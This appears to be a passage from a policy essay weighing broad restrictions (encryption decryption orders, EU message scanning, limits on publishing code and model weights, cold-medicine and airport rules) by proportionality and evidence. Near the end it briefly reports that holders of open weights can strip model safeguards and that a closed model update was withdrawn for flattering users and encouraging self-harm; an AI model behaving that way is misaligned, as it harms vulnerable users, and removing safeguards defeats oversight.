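*Podchasov v. Russia* arose from a 2017 order to the messaging company Telegram. Russia's security service demanded the information needed to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Some of Telegram's chats use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and recipient hold the keys. Telegram said it could not open those chats for six users without creating a weakness that would affect all users.

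Anton Podchasov, another user, complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the demand and the law behind it. That law made Telegram store communications data for a year and the content of messages for six months, as van 't Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain in *The European Court of Human Rights highlights the significance of encryption*. The judges unanimously found a violation of the right to respect for private life, according to Privacy International's *Podchasov v. Russia*. Privacy International had intervened in the case to defend encryption.

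In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court held that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. It accepted that protecting national security and preventing crime were legitimate aims. But it also accepted Telegram's argument that the company could read six suspects' messages only by weakening encryption for everyone, and this largely decided the question. An order naming six people would therefore restrict all users, including those who posed no threat, and criminals could use the same weakness to spy on them. The judges also noted that the police have other methods, such as infiltrating groups or examining seized devices.

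Verfassungsblog's *No Backdoor for Mass Surveillance* (2024) says the court made clear that weakening every citizen's encryption cannot be justified. That may be too broad. The court was judging a Russian law with very poor safeguards against abuse, and its argument about other users would no longer apply if someone invented a way to open one suspect's messages without weakening everyone else's encryption. Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, so the ruling matters mostly as guidance for the remaining member states.

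### Scanning private messages for child abuse

The EU has been negotiating a regulation against child sexual abuse since 2022. Critics call the regulation "Chat Control". The European Commission's original proposal included scanning end-to-end encrypted messages. The current dispute is mainly about whether companies may keep voluntarily scanning unencrypted messages.

They can do so now under a temporary regulation, which replaced one that expired in April 2026. Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* reports that on 9 July members of the European Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject the member states' position on the regulation, but this fell short of the 360 votes needed. Parliament obtained an exemption for end-to-end encrypted content, including messages that are about to be encrypted. This rules out client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the sender's device. According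 to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the temporary regulation lasts until 3 April 2028.

In the talks on permanent rules, at least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images, and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament also insists on a judge's permission.

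By late November the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent rules too. A new proposal from Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of member states, would remove this explicit protection, the German bar association warned in netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). The association thinks this could let companies use client-side scanning. The presidency would also make voluntary scanning permanent and add compulsory orders aimed at individual users or parts of a service, according to Head Topics' *Chat scanning*, a summary of a report on the leaked document. The member states' ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the final round of talks is due on 8 December.

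More than 600 scientists have urged the negotiators to reject indiscriminate scanning. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports their view that nobody can currently build a detector for new material or grooming with an error rate below a few percent. Even at 1%, a service that scanned 100 million innocent pictures would flag a million of them. Screening a population for terrorists has the same problem with false alarms. Matching known images should be much more accurate, because software only has to compare each picture with a list, though the scientists doubt that even this is as reliable as the software's makers claim.

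The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such images, disagrees. It says matching known images is effective and already in use, and its head of policy told TechRadar that searching only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse. Scale does matter, because scanning will find many real offences if they are common, whereas there may be no terrorist sleepers to find.

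The bar association argues that mass surveillance does not become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. Users have not agreed to it, except in the weak sense that they can move to an encrypted service. Offenders can move there too, so exempting encrypted messages is consistent with the reasoning in *Podchasov* but makes the scanning less useful. The CJEU might also reject the scanning without weighing its benefits against the intrusion, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the "essence" of each right absolutely. In 2014 the court found that records of calls left the essence of privacy intact because they did not show what people said. A year later, in *Schrems*, it held that giving public authorities general access to the content of communications would violate that essence. It is unclear how far this applies to scanning by private companies.

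### Publishing code and model weights in the United States

American judges usually first ask whether the law restricts speech, which the First Amendment protects. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must normally show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If the law is aimed at something else and restricts speech only incidentally, judges apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to serve an important interest and restrict speech no more than necessary to serve it. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that stop people from publishing without official permission.

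The main precedent on code began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials classed it as a munition, so he needed a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as export. The government worried that strong encryption would help hostile states and criminals hide their messages, though almost everyone else would have used it harmlessly.

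Bernstein sued, and a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write and read programs, is speech. In 1999 two of three judges on a federal appeals court agreed, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The third judge objected that code mainly makes a computer do something, whatever a few specialists use it for. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and did not allow applicants to go to court. They were also easy to get around. They did not cover printed books, so a foreigner could legally buy the code on paper and type it in.

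The appeals court then withdrew the 1999 opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. The withdrawn opinion does not bind any court, although people often cite *Bernstein* as having settled that code is speech. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in 2001 that code can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

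Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights work mainly as instructions for machines, whereas people use source code to communicate with each other. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have repeatedly upheld limits even on source code, and predicts that limits on models with hazardous capabilities will survive, often under intermediate scrutiny. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and build on their results, and people use the models to write and to find information. A rule against publishing weights would look more like a restriction on content if it were based on what the models might tell people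 than if it were based on their use for breaking into computers.

Whether model weights are speech is still unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections either way. That seems prudent, because a court could otherwise strike down the whole system after years of work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* likewise concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection without ruling out regulation.

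Most of American law's standard safeguards for speech when the government requires a licence come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and prove that the film is unlawful. If he wants to ban it, a court must promptly review the decision. Other cases require clear criteria, so that officials cannot refuse a licence merely because they dislike the applicant. The rules Bernstein faced met almost none of these requirements.

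Deadlines are harder to design for model weights than for films. If a censor misses his deadline and a cinema shows an obscene film, a court can still stop later screenings, but nobody can recall a dangerous model that a developer publishes after a regulator misses a deadline. A licensing law could require developers to keep the weights private until a judge had ruled, but it would then need a short deadline for the judge too, since a year's delay might make the model worthless.

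A judge faced a similar imbalance in 1979, when the US government asked him to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He granted a temporary order, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, while wrongly blocking it would take away some freedom to publish. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed much the same information. So even a court willing to act on a small chance of disaster can achieve little once other people can publish the same thing.

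### Alexy's weight formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to show that the fourth step of the proportionality test is more than intuition. His formula compares the burden on a right with the importance of what the restriction protects:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

I₁, on the top line, is how seriously the measure interferes with the right. I₂, on the bottom line, is how serious the harm would be if the state did not act. Both take the value 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. A₁ and A₂ are the importance of the two principles in the abstract, and they cancel out when they are equal. R₁ and R₂ are how reliable the factual claims on each side are. They take the value 1 if the claims are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The measure is disproportionate if W is above 1 and allowed if W is below 1. If W is exactly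 1, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

Suppose a law requires everyone who downloads a powerful AI model to prove their identity. The burden is light (1) and certain (1), so the top line is 1 × 1 = 1. The law is meant to prevent a deadly attack, which is serious (4), but the claim that it would do so is only "not evidently false" (1/4), so the bottom line is 4 × 1/4 = 1. W is therefore 1, and parliament may choose whether to adopt the law. If new evidence makes the claim plausible (1/2), the bottom line rises to 2, W falls to 1/2, and the law is proportionate.

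The table gives W for heavier burdens as well, assuming in every case that the danger is serious and the burden certain.

| Burden on each person | Claim not evidently false | Claim plausible | Claim certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, such as an identity check | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate, such as a long wait for access | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Serious, such as losing one's livelihood | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Heavier burdens need better evidence, which is close to what the German court decided about profile searches. An official also cannot justify just any measure by imagining a worse catastrophe, because I₂ never rises above 4. But an attack that kills ten people and one that kills 10 million both count as serious, although the break-even burden for the second would be a million times higher. Alexy allows a finer scale with nine grades, but any scale with a top grade will treat some very different disasters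 alike.

Reliability also differs from probability. Scientists may be certain that a danger has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, and a court that entered a 1 for that certainty would overstate the danger enormously. The formula is better suited to disputes about familiar harms, such as Alexy's example of health warnings on cigarettes, than to those about rare catastrophes.

### Should the number of people burdened count?

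Alexy's formula has no term for the number of people affected. A law that records the phone calls of 1,000 people gets the same score as one that records the calls of 450 million if the intrusion on each person is the same. The judges in *Digital Rights Ireland* clearly thought the number mattered, while Judge Haas, who dissented in the German case, thought it did not.

A court would be wrong to multiply the burden by the number of people, because every tax and traffic light in a large country would then count as a serious interference. A law that burdens more people usually also protects more, and a court that counted everyone the law burdens would also have to count everyone it protects. When both numbers grow together, they cancel out, as N did in the break-even formula.

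The number of people affected can still be a sign of a low base rate. If police keep the records of 1,000 people who were near a murder, each has some connection with the crime, but if they keep everyone's records, hardly anyone does. The CJEU's complaint about people with no link to serious crime is mostly about this low base rate, which a court can take into account when it estimates the measure's benefit.

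Some harms also exist only when a measure covers nearly everyone. A weakness built into a whole messaging service can expose all its users through a single theft, whereas weakening one account endangers only that user. A government that holds everyone's records can look up any future opponent, which it could not do with the records of 1,000 suspects. Such harms are reasons to rate the interference as more serious, without multiplying it by the number of people affected. An identity check for downloading software does not become oppressive just because a million people undergo it, but a permanent government list of everyone who uses the software might be oppressive.

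### Is the weighing arbitrary?

The legal philosopher Stavros Tsakyrakis attacked the whole method in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argued that judges have no common scale for measuring liberty against security, so the language of weighing makes a moral choice look like a measurement. He also thought the method weakens rights, because it treats each right as one interest among others, which a strong enough opposing interest can always defeat, and gives some weight even to interests that deserve none. One of his examples was a 1994 case in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld Austria's seizure of a film that offended Catholics. Tsakyrakis objected to weighing the believers' offence against the film-maker's freedom at all, because he did not think freedom of expression should depend on how many people take offence or how strongly.

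The table supports part of this criticism. When the claim about the danger is plausible, a ban on publishing weights is a matter for parliament if a judge calls the burden moderate, but unlawful if the judge calls it serious. The burden may well be moderate for a hobbyist, and it may be serious for a small company built on open models. The judge cannot use Alexy's numbers to decide which of them to consider.

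Kai Möller replied in *Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (2012) that Tsakyrakis had taken the metaphor of a balance too literally. He argued that judges can "balance" by giving moral reasons why one consideration should prevail over another, without measuring both on a single scale. The test also allows them to give no weight to an interest such as the wish to silence others. Its four steps set out the moral questions judges have to answer.

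Möller's reply is a good answer to the charge that proportionality avoids moral argument, but a weaker one to the worry that it erodes rights, because a judge who reasons carefully may still let a right give way whenever the danger seems large enough. The CJEU's data retention rulings partly support this worry, since the court has allowed general retention for more purposes over time. But in *Podchasov* and the German case, the same test protected people from governments that cited terrorism, mainly because the judges asked what evidence there was and whom else the measure would affect.

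## What did earlier general restrictions cost and prevent?

Courts ask governments for evidence that a restriction works, but most governments have little. American limits on the sale of cold medicine are an exception, because economists have measured both their effect on illegal drug production and the burden on people with colds. The evidence on airport security, explosive ingredients and sealed packaging is thinner, mostly because the crimes these restrictions target are so rare.

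### Cold medicine and methamphetamine

Pseudoephedrine clears a blocked nose, and it is also a main ingredient of the illegal stimulant methamphetamine. Making it, or its close relative ephedrine, takes a large and complex industrial plant, so methamphetamine producers have to divert supplies meant for medicine. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how the United States restricted these supplies in stages. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not tablets, and a 1993 law covered ephedrine tablets. Laws in 1996 and 2000 covered larger sales of other products but exempted blister packs. Each time, producers switched to products that were still unregulated, and many ended up buying ordinary cold tablets from pharmacies.

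The biggest success came in mid-1995, when the authorities shut down a company that had been diverting methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) found in *The War on Drugs* that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved, and methamphetamine use among arrestees fell by 55%. The study mainly compares the months before and after the shutdown, so something else could have contributed, but a sudden shortage is by far the most likely explanation for such large, simultaneous changes in price and purity.

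The effect did not last. The price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Property and violent crime never fell substantially. Still, fewer people needed hospital treatment for a year or so, and the operation placed no burden on people buying cold medicine.

In the next round of rules, between 2004 and 2006, 35 states limited how much cold medicine a person could buy, typically to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine in 30 days, and made shops keep it behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required buyers to show identification, and 24 required a logbook much like the Victorian arsenic register. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

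A simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of these laws. By 2007 police were finding fewer than half as many methamphetamine laboratories as before 2004, but the decline had begun before the states acted. States adopted their limits in different months, so Dobkin and colleagues compared the change in states that had just adopted limits with the change in states that had not yet done so, allowing for each state's underlying trend.

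On this comparison, the limits led police to discover 36% fewer laboratories, or about five fewer a month in the average state. The number fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories, 54% for slightly larger ones and 22% for the largest, though the last of these falls could have been chance. The true reduction may have been somewhat bigger, because some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks and so probably found laboratories they would otherwise have missed.

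Drug use did not detectably change. The share of workers who tested positive stayed the same, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of its earlier level. Hospital tests and drug arrests also showed no clear change, though those estimates were less precise. Urine tests are a crude measure, since they detect the drug for three to five days and a user who halved the dose would usually still test positive. But if methamphetamine had become scarce, its price should have risen, and it did not. Purity, if anything, went up slightly.

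### Where the drug came from instead

Imports from Mexico are the likely explanation. Small American laboratories had never supplied most of the market. Dobkin and colleagues cite an estimate that large laboratories, mainly in Mexico, supplied about 65% of it just before the state laws and about 80% afterwards. Seizures at the south-western border also rose by 19% between 2004 and 2006, although seizures depend partly on how hard officers look.

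Freylejer and Orr (2023) tried to measure this displacement directly. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports their results. The controls more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. In areas far from the border, the imported share of the drug then rose from about 40% to between 60% and 75%. This switch to imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred.

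The imported drug was also cheaper and purer than what it replaced, according to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, which draws on interviews with users. American overdose deaths from stimulants of this kind rose more than sevenfold between 2012 and 2019. The pharmacy rules removed some of the Mexican producers' competitors, but those producers were expanding anyway, so the rules should not be blamed for most of the rise.

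So the limits succeeded in closing home laboratories, which can catch fire and leave toxic waste, but not in reducing drug use. It is easy to mistake the first result for the second, because police count laboratories and officials can cite the count. The UN drugs office's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports that the number of laboratories dismantled worldwide fell by 94% between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of the drug tripled. It attributes the fall in laboratories to larger-scale production, moves to countries with weaker controls and a narrower definition of a laboratory.

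Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a doctor's prescription. Groups of buyers had been getting round the purchase limits by each making many small purchases, a practice known as "smurfing". *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2015) compares Mississippi with a "synthetic" version of it, a mix of other places, mainly Tennessee, Missouri, Kentucky and the District of Columbia, weighted to resemble Mississippi before the law. Over the next two years police seized 766 small laboratories in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 estimated for the synthetic one. When the researchers repeated the comparison for each of the other states, as if it had passed the law instead, none showed so large a drop. But they again found no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

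### What people with colds lost

Pharmacists cannot tell which customers want cold medicine to treat a cold and which want it to make methamphetamine, so restrictions on its sale affect both. To estimate what these restrictions cost people with colds, Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015), in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, asked 2,000 people online to choose between imaginary packets of cold medicine with different prices and restrictions. On average, people would accept a packet kept behind the counter if it was $9.68 cheaper, and one that needed a prescription if it was $14.17 cheaper, not counting the doctor's fee.

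Legitimate buyers purchase about 57 million boxes a year, so keeping every box behind the counter would cost them around 550 million dollars annually, or nearly 2 dollars for every American. This estimate is uncertain because people may exaggerate an inconvenience they only imagine, and because the same survey implied, implausibly, that they would pay extra to have a purchase limit. The cost could easily be half as much, but even that would not be trivial. Nobody had estimated the cost when the laws passed.

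The case for such a rule depends heavily on where it applies, as some rough arithmetic shows. Five fewer laboratories a month in each state is about 3,100 a year nationwide, so $550 million is about $180,000 per laboratory. Mississippi's prescription rule added about $4.50 of inconvenience per box. If its residents buy 1% of the nation's boxes, in line with their share of the population, the extra cost was about $2,000 per laboratory, or about $13,000 with a $25 doctor's fee added to every box. The stricter rule looks much cheaper because Mississippi had so many small laboratories to close.

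The rule also harmed shoppers in a way the survey only partly captures. Many switched to unrestricted products containing phenylephrine, another decongestant, or bought it because manufacturers had put it in familiar products. Middleton (2023), in *FDA Advisory Panel Rules that Oral Phenylephrine Is Ineffective*, notes that doctors had doubted for decades whether it worked when swallowed. In 2024 the FDA, the American medicines regulator, proposed to stop companies selling it as an oral decongestant after its own review found it ineffective. The rule had therefore left millions of people buying a medicine that didn't work, though it had looked mild because a substitute was easy to buy.

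### Air travel after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airports to screen all checked bags for explosives by the end of 2002. In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) used differences in when airports introduced the screening to estimate that it reduced passenger numbers by about 6% overall and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports.

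Some of these people drove instead, and driving is much more dangerous per mile than flying. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimate that this caused about 130 additional road deaths in the last three months of 2002 alone. They inferred that number from the fall in passengers and assumptions about how many of the lost passengers drove and how far, so it is much less certain than the fall itself.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer had earlier studied how fear of flying after the September 11 attacks affected road safety. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), he compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated that 353 more people had died because they avoided flying, which is more than the 246 passengers and crew whom the hijackers killed on the four planes. He later estimated that about 1,500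 people had died this way in the first twelve months after the attacks.

Other researchers have questioned whether all of these people died because they had switched from planes to cars. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found that road deaths rose in the north-eastern states although people there were not driving more, and suggested that stress had made them drive worse. The attacks, not the security rules, caused most of the road deaths that Gigerenzer counted, and visible security may even have brought some nervous passengers back to flying. Only the estimate by Blalock and his colleagues measures harm from the restriction itself.

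Two other measures show how much the design of a restriction matters. Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and the government put many more armed air marshals on flights. Mark Stewart and John Mueller compared the two in *A Risk and Cost-Benefit Assessment of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008). They assumed that without new security, an attack like those of 2001 would kill 3,000 people once every ten years, an average of 300 deaths a year. They judged that the doors removed about a sixth of this risk and the marshals about a sixtieth, mainly because marshals are on only a small share of flights.

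| | Annual cost | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger cockpit doors | 40 million dollars | 50 | 800,000 dollars |
| Air marshals | 900 million dollars | 5 | 180 million dollars |

American regulators commonly accept a cost of 1 million to 10 million dollars to save a life. By that standard, the doors are easily worth their cost, but the marshals are far too expensive. The shares of risk are judgements rather than measurements, but modest errors in them would not change this conclusion. The marshals would have to prevent 90 deaths a year, 18 times as many as Stewart and Mueller assumed, to bring their cost down to 10 million dollars per life saved.

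The calculation did not account for the doors also protecting a pilot who means harm. In 2015 a co-pilot of the airline Germanwings locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. On Stewart and Mueller's figures, one such crash cancels three years of the doors' benefit.

### Taking off shoes

In December 2001 a British man, Richard Reid, tried to light explosives hidden in his shoe on a flight from Paris to Miami. Other passengers overpowered him. Screeners soon began asking some travellers to take off their shoes, and in August 2006 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required almost everyone at American airports to do so. The government ended the general requirement in July 2025.

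There was a plausible case for the rule. If 700 million passengers a year each lost half a minute, and their time was worth $20 an hour, the rule cost about $117 million a year. If a bomb would kill 200 people, and a life is worth $10 million, the rule would break even by preventing one bombing every 17 years. That might have seemed a reasonable bet in 2002 and a poor one a few years later.

Meanwhile, plotters turned to other methods. A group in Britain planned in 2006 to use liquid explosives, a man on a flight to Detroit in 2009 hid a bomb in his underwear, and in 2010 plotters sent bombs as air cargo inside printers. Each plot avoided what screeners had most recently learned to look for. Nobody is known to have tried a shoe bomb on an American flight again, so the shoe rule may have worked, but it may only have led plotters to hide bombs elsewhere.

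From 2011 the TSA let vetted travellers and young children keep their shoes on, and it later did the same for people aged 75 and over. So officials had accepted for more than a decade that many passengers could safely keep their shoes on before they dropped the rule for everyone else. An official who ends such a rule will be blamed if a bomb goes off the next year, but no official loses a job for keeping a rule that delays each passenger by half a minute. If the rule had had a fixed expiry date, someone would at least have had to argue for renewing it.

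### Ingredients for explosives

Since February 2021, the European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 has barred members of the public from buying or possessing certain ingredients of home-made explosives above set concentrations. The limit is 12% for hydrogen peroxide, which people use in weaker forms to bleach hair and disinfect wounds. Governments can choose to license private buyers for somewhat stronger versions of some of these chemicals. Businesses can still buy the restricted chemicals if they show what they need them for. Sellers, including online marketplaces, must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. Shop staff therefore do part of the work of spotting attackers, much as manufacturers do when they screen orders for synthetic DNA.

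Most households lose very little because weaker products remain on sale. The burden falls mainly on hobbyists and on sellers, who have to train staff and check customers.

The benefit is much harder to establish. When the European Commission reviewed the 2013 regulation, it concluded that the rules had helped reduce the threat. Its evidence was mostly about access, such as fewer of the chemicals on open sale and more reports to the police, and it had no count of attacks prevented. The Commission also thought the rules were too weak, so it proposed the current ones in 2018. Terrorists had used home-made explosives in Paris in November 2015 and in Brussels in March 2016, while the 2013 regulation was in force.

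Reports also help only if someone acts on them. Before Anders Breivik bombed government offices in Oslo in 2011, Norway's security service received a customs tip about a small purchase he had made from a Polish chemicals dealer, but did not follow it up in time. Breivik had also registered a farm, which gave him a plausible reason to buy fertiliser, so a rule requiring buyers to give a professional reason might not have stopped him.

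Some later attackers in Europe did not use explosives. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people with a lorry. No study has shown that chemical controls drove attackers to use vehicles instead, and a lorry is easier to get than a bomb even without such controls.

### Sealed packages

In 1982 seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that somebody had filled with cyanide. The poisoner had apparently tampered with bottles and put them back on store shelves. Nobody has been convicted of the murders. Within weeks, federal regulators required manufacturers to seal most non-prescription medicines so that buyers could see whether anyone had opened them.

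Sealing a package costs a few cents, and removing the seal takes the buyer a few seconds. If sealing adds 2 cents to each of a billion packages a year, it costs 20 million dollars annually. With a life valued at 10 million dollars, the rule would have to save two lives a year to break even. Unlike the logbook for cold medicine, seals affect all buyers equally and require no record of them.

Tamper-evident seals did not end the poisonings. A woman in New York State died from poisoned Tylenol in 1986. Later that year, Stella Nickell killed her husband in Washington State with poisoned Excedrin capsules. She put other poisoned bottles in shops to make his death look like the work of a stranger, and one of them killed a woman. In 1991 two more people in the state died from poisoned capsules of Sudafed, a cold medicine, which a man had planted to disguise an attempt to murder his wife. Seals stop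 someone who opens a bottle in a shop and puts it back, but a patient poisoner can work at home and repair the package, or rely on the buyer not to look. In 1986 the makers of Tylenol stopped selling it in capsules that people could pull apart, which were the easiest place to put the poison.

No controlled study has measured what the seals achieved. All American shops got them at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and such murders were too rare to show a trend.

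### Which features went with success?

The cases differ most in where the rule takes hold and what an offender can do instead.

| Restriction | Point of control | Offender's alternatives | Burden on ordinary people | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in drug ingredients, 1995 | One supplier | Few at first | Almost none | Large, but mostly gone in 18 months |
| Limits on cold medicine | Every pharmacy | Imported drugs | Perhaps 10 dollars a box | A third fewer laboratories, no clear change in drug use |
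| Cockpit doors | Every airliner | Other targets | Almost none | Probably large for hijacking |
| Removing shoes | Every passenger | Other hiding places | About half a minute a trip | Unknown |
| Limits on explosive ingredients | Every seller | Other weapons, false business purposes | Small for most, larger for hobbyists | Less access, effect on attacks unknown |
| Sealed medicines | Every manufacturer | More careful tampering | A few cents | Probably useful, never measured |

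In the drug cases, restrictions worked better when there were few suppliers to control. Giommoni and colleagues examined 37 interventions against drug ingredients and judged 14 effective: both closures of rogue companies, five of the ten controls on wholesalers, and seven of the 25 controls on shops. The numbers are small, and several of the shop controls count as effective only because they reduced the number of drug laboratories. Still, the ranking makes sense, because large drug producers don't buy their ingredients in shop-sized quantities.

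Restrictions seem to have a more lasting effect when the restricted item has poor substitutes. After the United States regulated sodium permanganate, a chemical used to process cocaine, in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%, with little recovery seven or eight years later. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that the effect lasted because cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot easily move. They also warn that such remarkable findings need confirmation from other countries. Europe also buys its cocaine from South America, so it should have seen a similar shock if the regulation was the cause.

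The pharmacy rules, and probably the seals, worked better against opportunistic offenders than against determined ones. The pharmacy rules stopped people cooking small batches but did not stop large producers, and a seal should stop someone acting on impulse in a shop more reliably than someone planning a murder. Whether that is enough depends on who does most of the harm. Small laboratories caused most of the local fires and pollution but supplied a minority of the drug, so the rules worked well against fires and pollution but badly against the drug supply.

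A rule with a low burden may still be ineffective, but people lose little if it is. Sealed packages have cost buyers a few cents each, while keeping cold medicine behind the counter has cost them around half a billion dollars a year, and that money was wasted if the measures prevented nothing.

### Why a lack of attacks proves little

When attacks are rare, the absence of attacks since a restriction began, which its supporters often cite, is weak evidence that it works. If a type of attack happens once a decade on average and a government introduces a useless rule, there is still a 37% chance that the next ten years will pass without an attack. Thirty quiet years would be stronger evidence, because the chance of that under a useless rule is only about 5%, but by then the technology, the attackers and much of the rest of the security system would have changed too.

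Governments also tend to adopt these rules just after an attack. If attacks come at random, the years after a bad one will usually be quieter even without new rules. Several changes normally happen at once, too. After 2001, airports introduced new screening, airlines installed new cockpit doors, and passengers became much readier to fight a hijacker, so we cannot credit any one of these changes with the absence of another such hijacking.

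In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners who miss that much are unlikely to have caught most of the bombers who tried, so very few probably tried, either because few wanted to or because the prospect of a search deterred them. Deterrence is plausible because a bomber does not know how poor the search is, but nobody can count the people deterred.

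A few failures also don't prove that a rule is useless. Given the deaths from poisoned medicine after 1982, seals could have prevented twenty others or none. Methamphetamine laboratories were easier to study because police were finding about 14 a month in the average state, enough for a change of a third to stand out. Phasing in a rule place by place, as the states did by accident, produces good evidence of its benefits when the harm is that common, but mainly evidence of its burden when the harm is a rare attack. Blalock and his colleagues, for example, could estimate how many passengers baggage screening drove away but not how many bombings it prevented.

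## How much harm could open-weight releases add?

A limit on publishing model weights can prevent only the harm that publication would add beyond what people could already do, which is called its marginal risk. If an attacker could do the same damage with a search engine, a textbook or a closed model, keeping the weights private would not protect his victims. The evidence on marginal risk differs greatly between biological weapons, computer attacks and sexual imagery.

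### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) brought the idea into the debate over open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They objected that a model may give accurate information about dangerous germs without adding to the harm, because the same information is already online.

They proposed that an analyst take six steps: name the threat and the likely attackers, estimate the risk without open models, list the existing defences, look for evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined had not completed all the steps. Some of them worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method can produce findings that go against such companies' interests. In 2024 they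 judged the added risk to be low for finding flaws in software and considerable for sexual imagery made without consent.

In the terms of the break-even formula, let m₀ be the share of people who would attempt an attack without the release, and p₀ their chance of success. Let m₁ and p₁ be the same quantities after the release. The marginal risk per person per year is

(m₁ × p₁ − m₀ × p₀) × H

It also limits e, the share of successful attacks that a restriction prevents. If a release would raise the number of successful attacks from 10 a year to 14, even a ban that everyone obeyed would prevent only 4 of the 14, so e could not exceed 29%.

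How much harm a release could add depends on the baseline. A new model may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine, less to what they can do with a closed chatbot, and almost nothing to what they can do with last month's open model. The last comparison is misleading if every developer relies on it. If each of 20 releases raises the chance of a successful attack by 10% over the one before, the chance ends up 6.7 times as high as before the first. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn of this accumulation in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their warning is notable because some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes some of the most capable open models.

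### Why open weights raise the risk

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use or recall it. The developer also cannot rely on the model's safeguards, because people who have the weights can remove those safeguards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its closed models after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Four months later the company released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that it could not withdraw in this way. People went on to download that model more than 3 million times a month.

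Kapoor and colleagues point out that people also get round the safeguards of closed models, so a fair comparison should be based on how well those safeguards work in practice. Because nobody can recall an open model, any estimate of its risk on the day of release is provisional. Attackers may later find better tools to use with the same weights, while defenders may use the model to fix the weaknesses attackers look for.

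### What a model adds for different attackers

How much harm a model adds depends on what the attacker lacks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, rates attackers on six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. These attributes help to explain the difference between opportunistic and sophisticated attackers, although Zhang does not sort attackers into those two groups.

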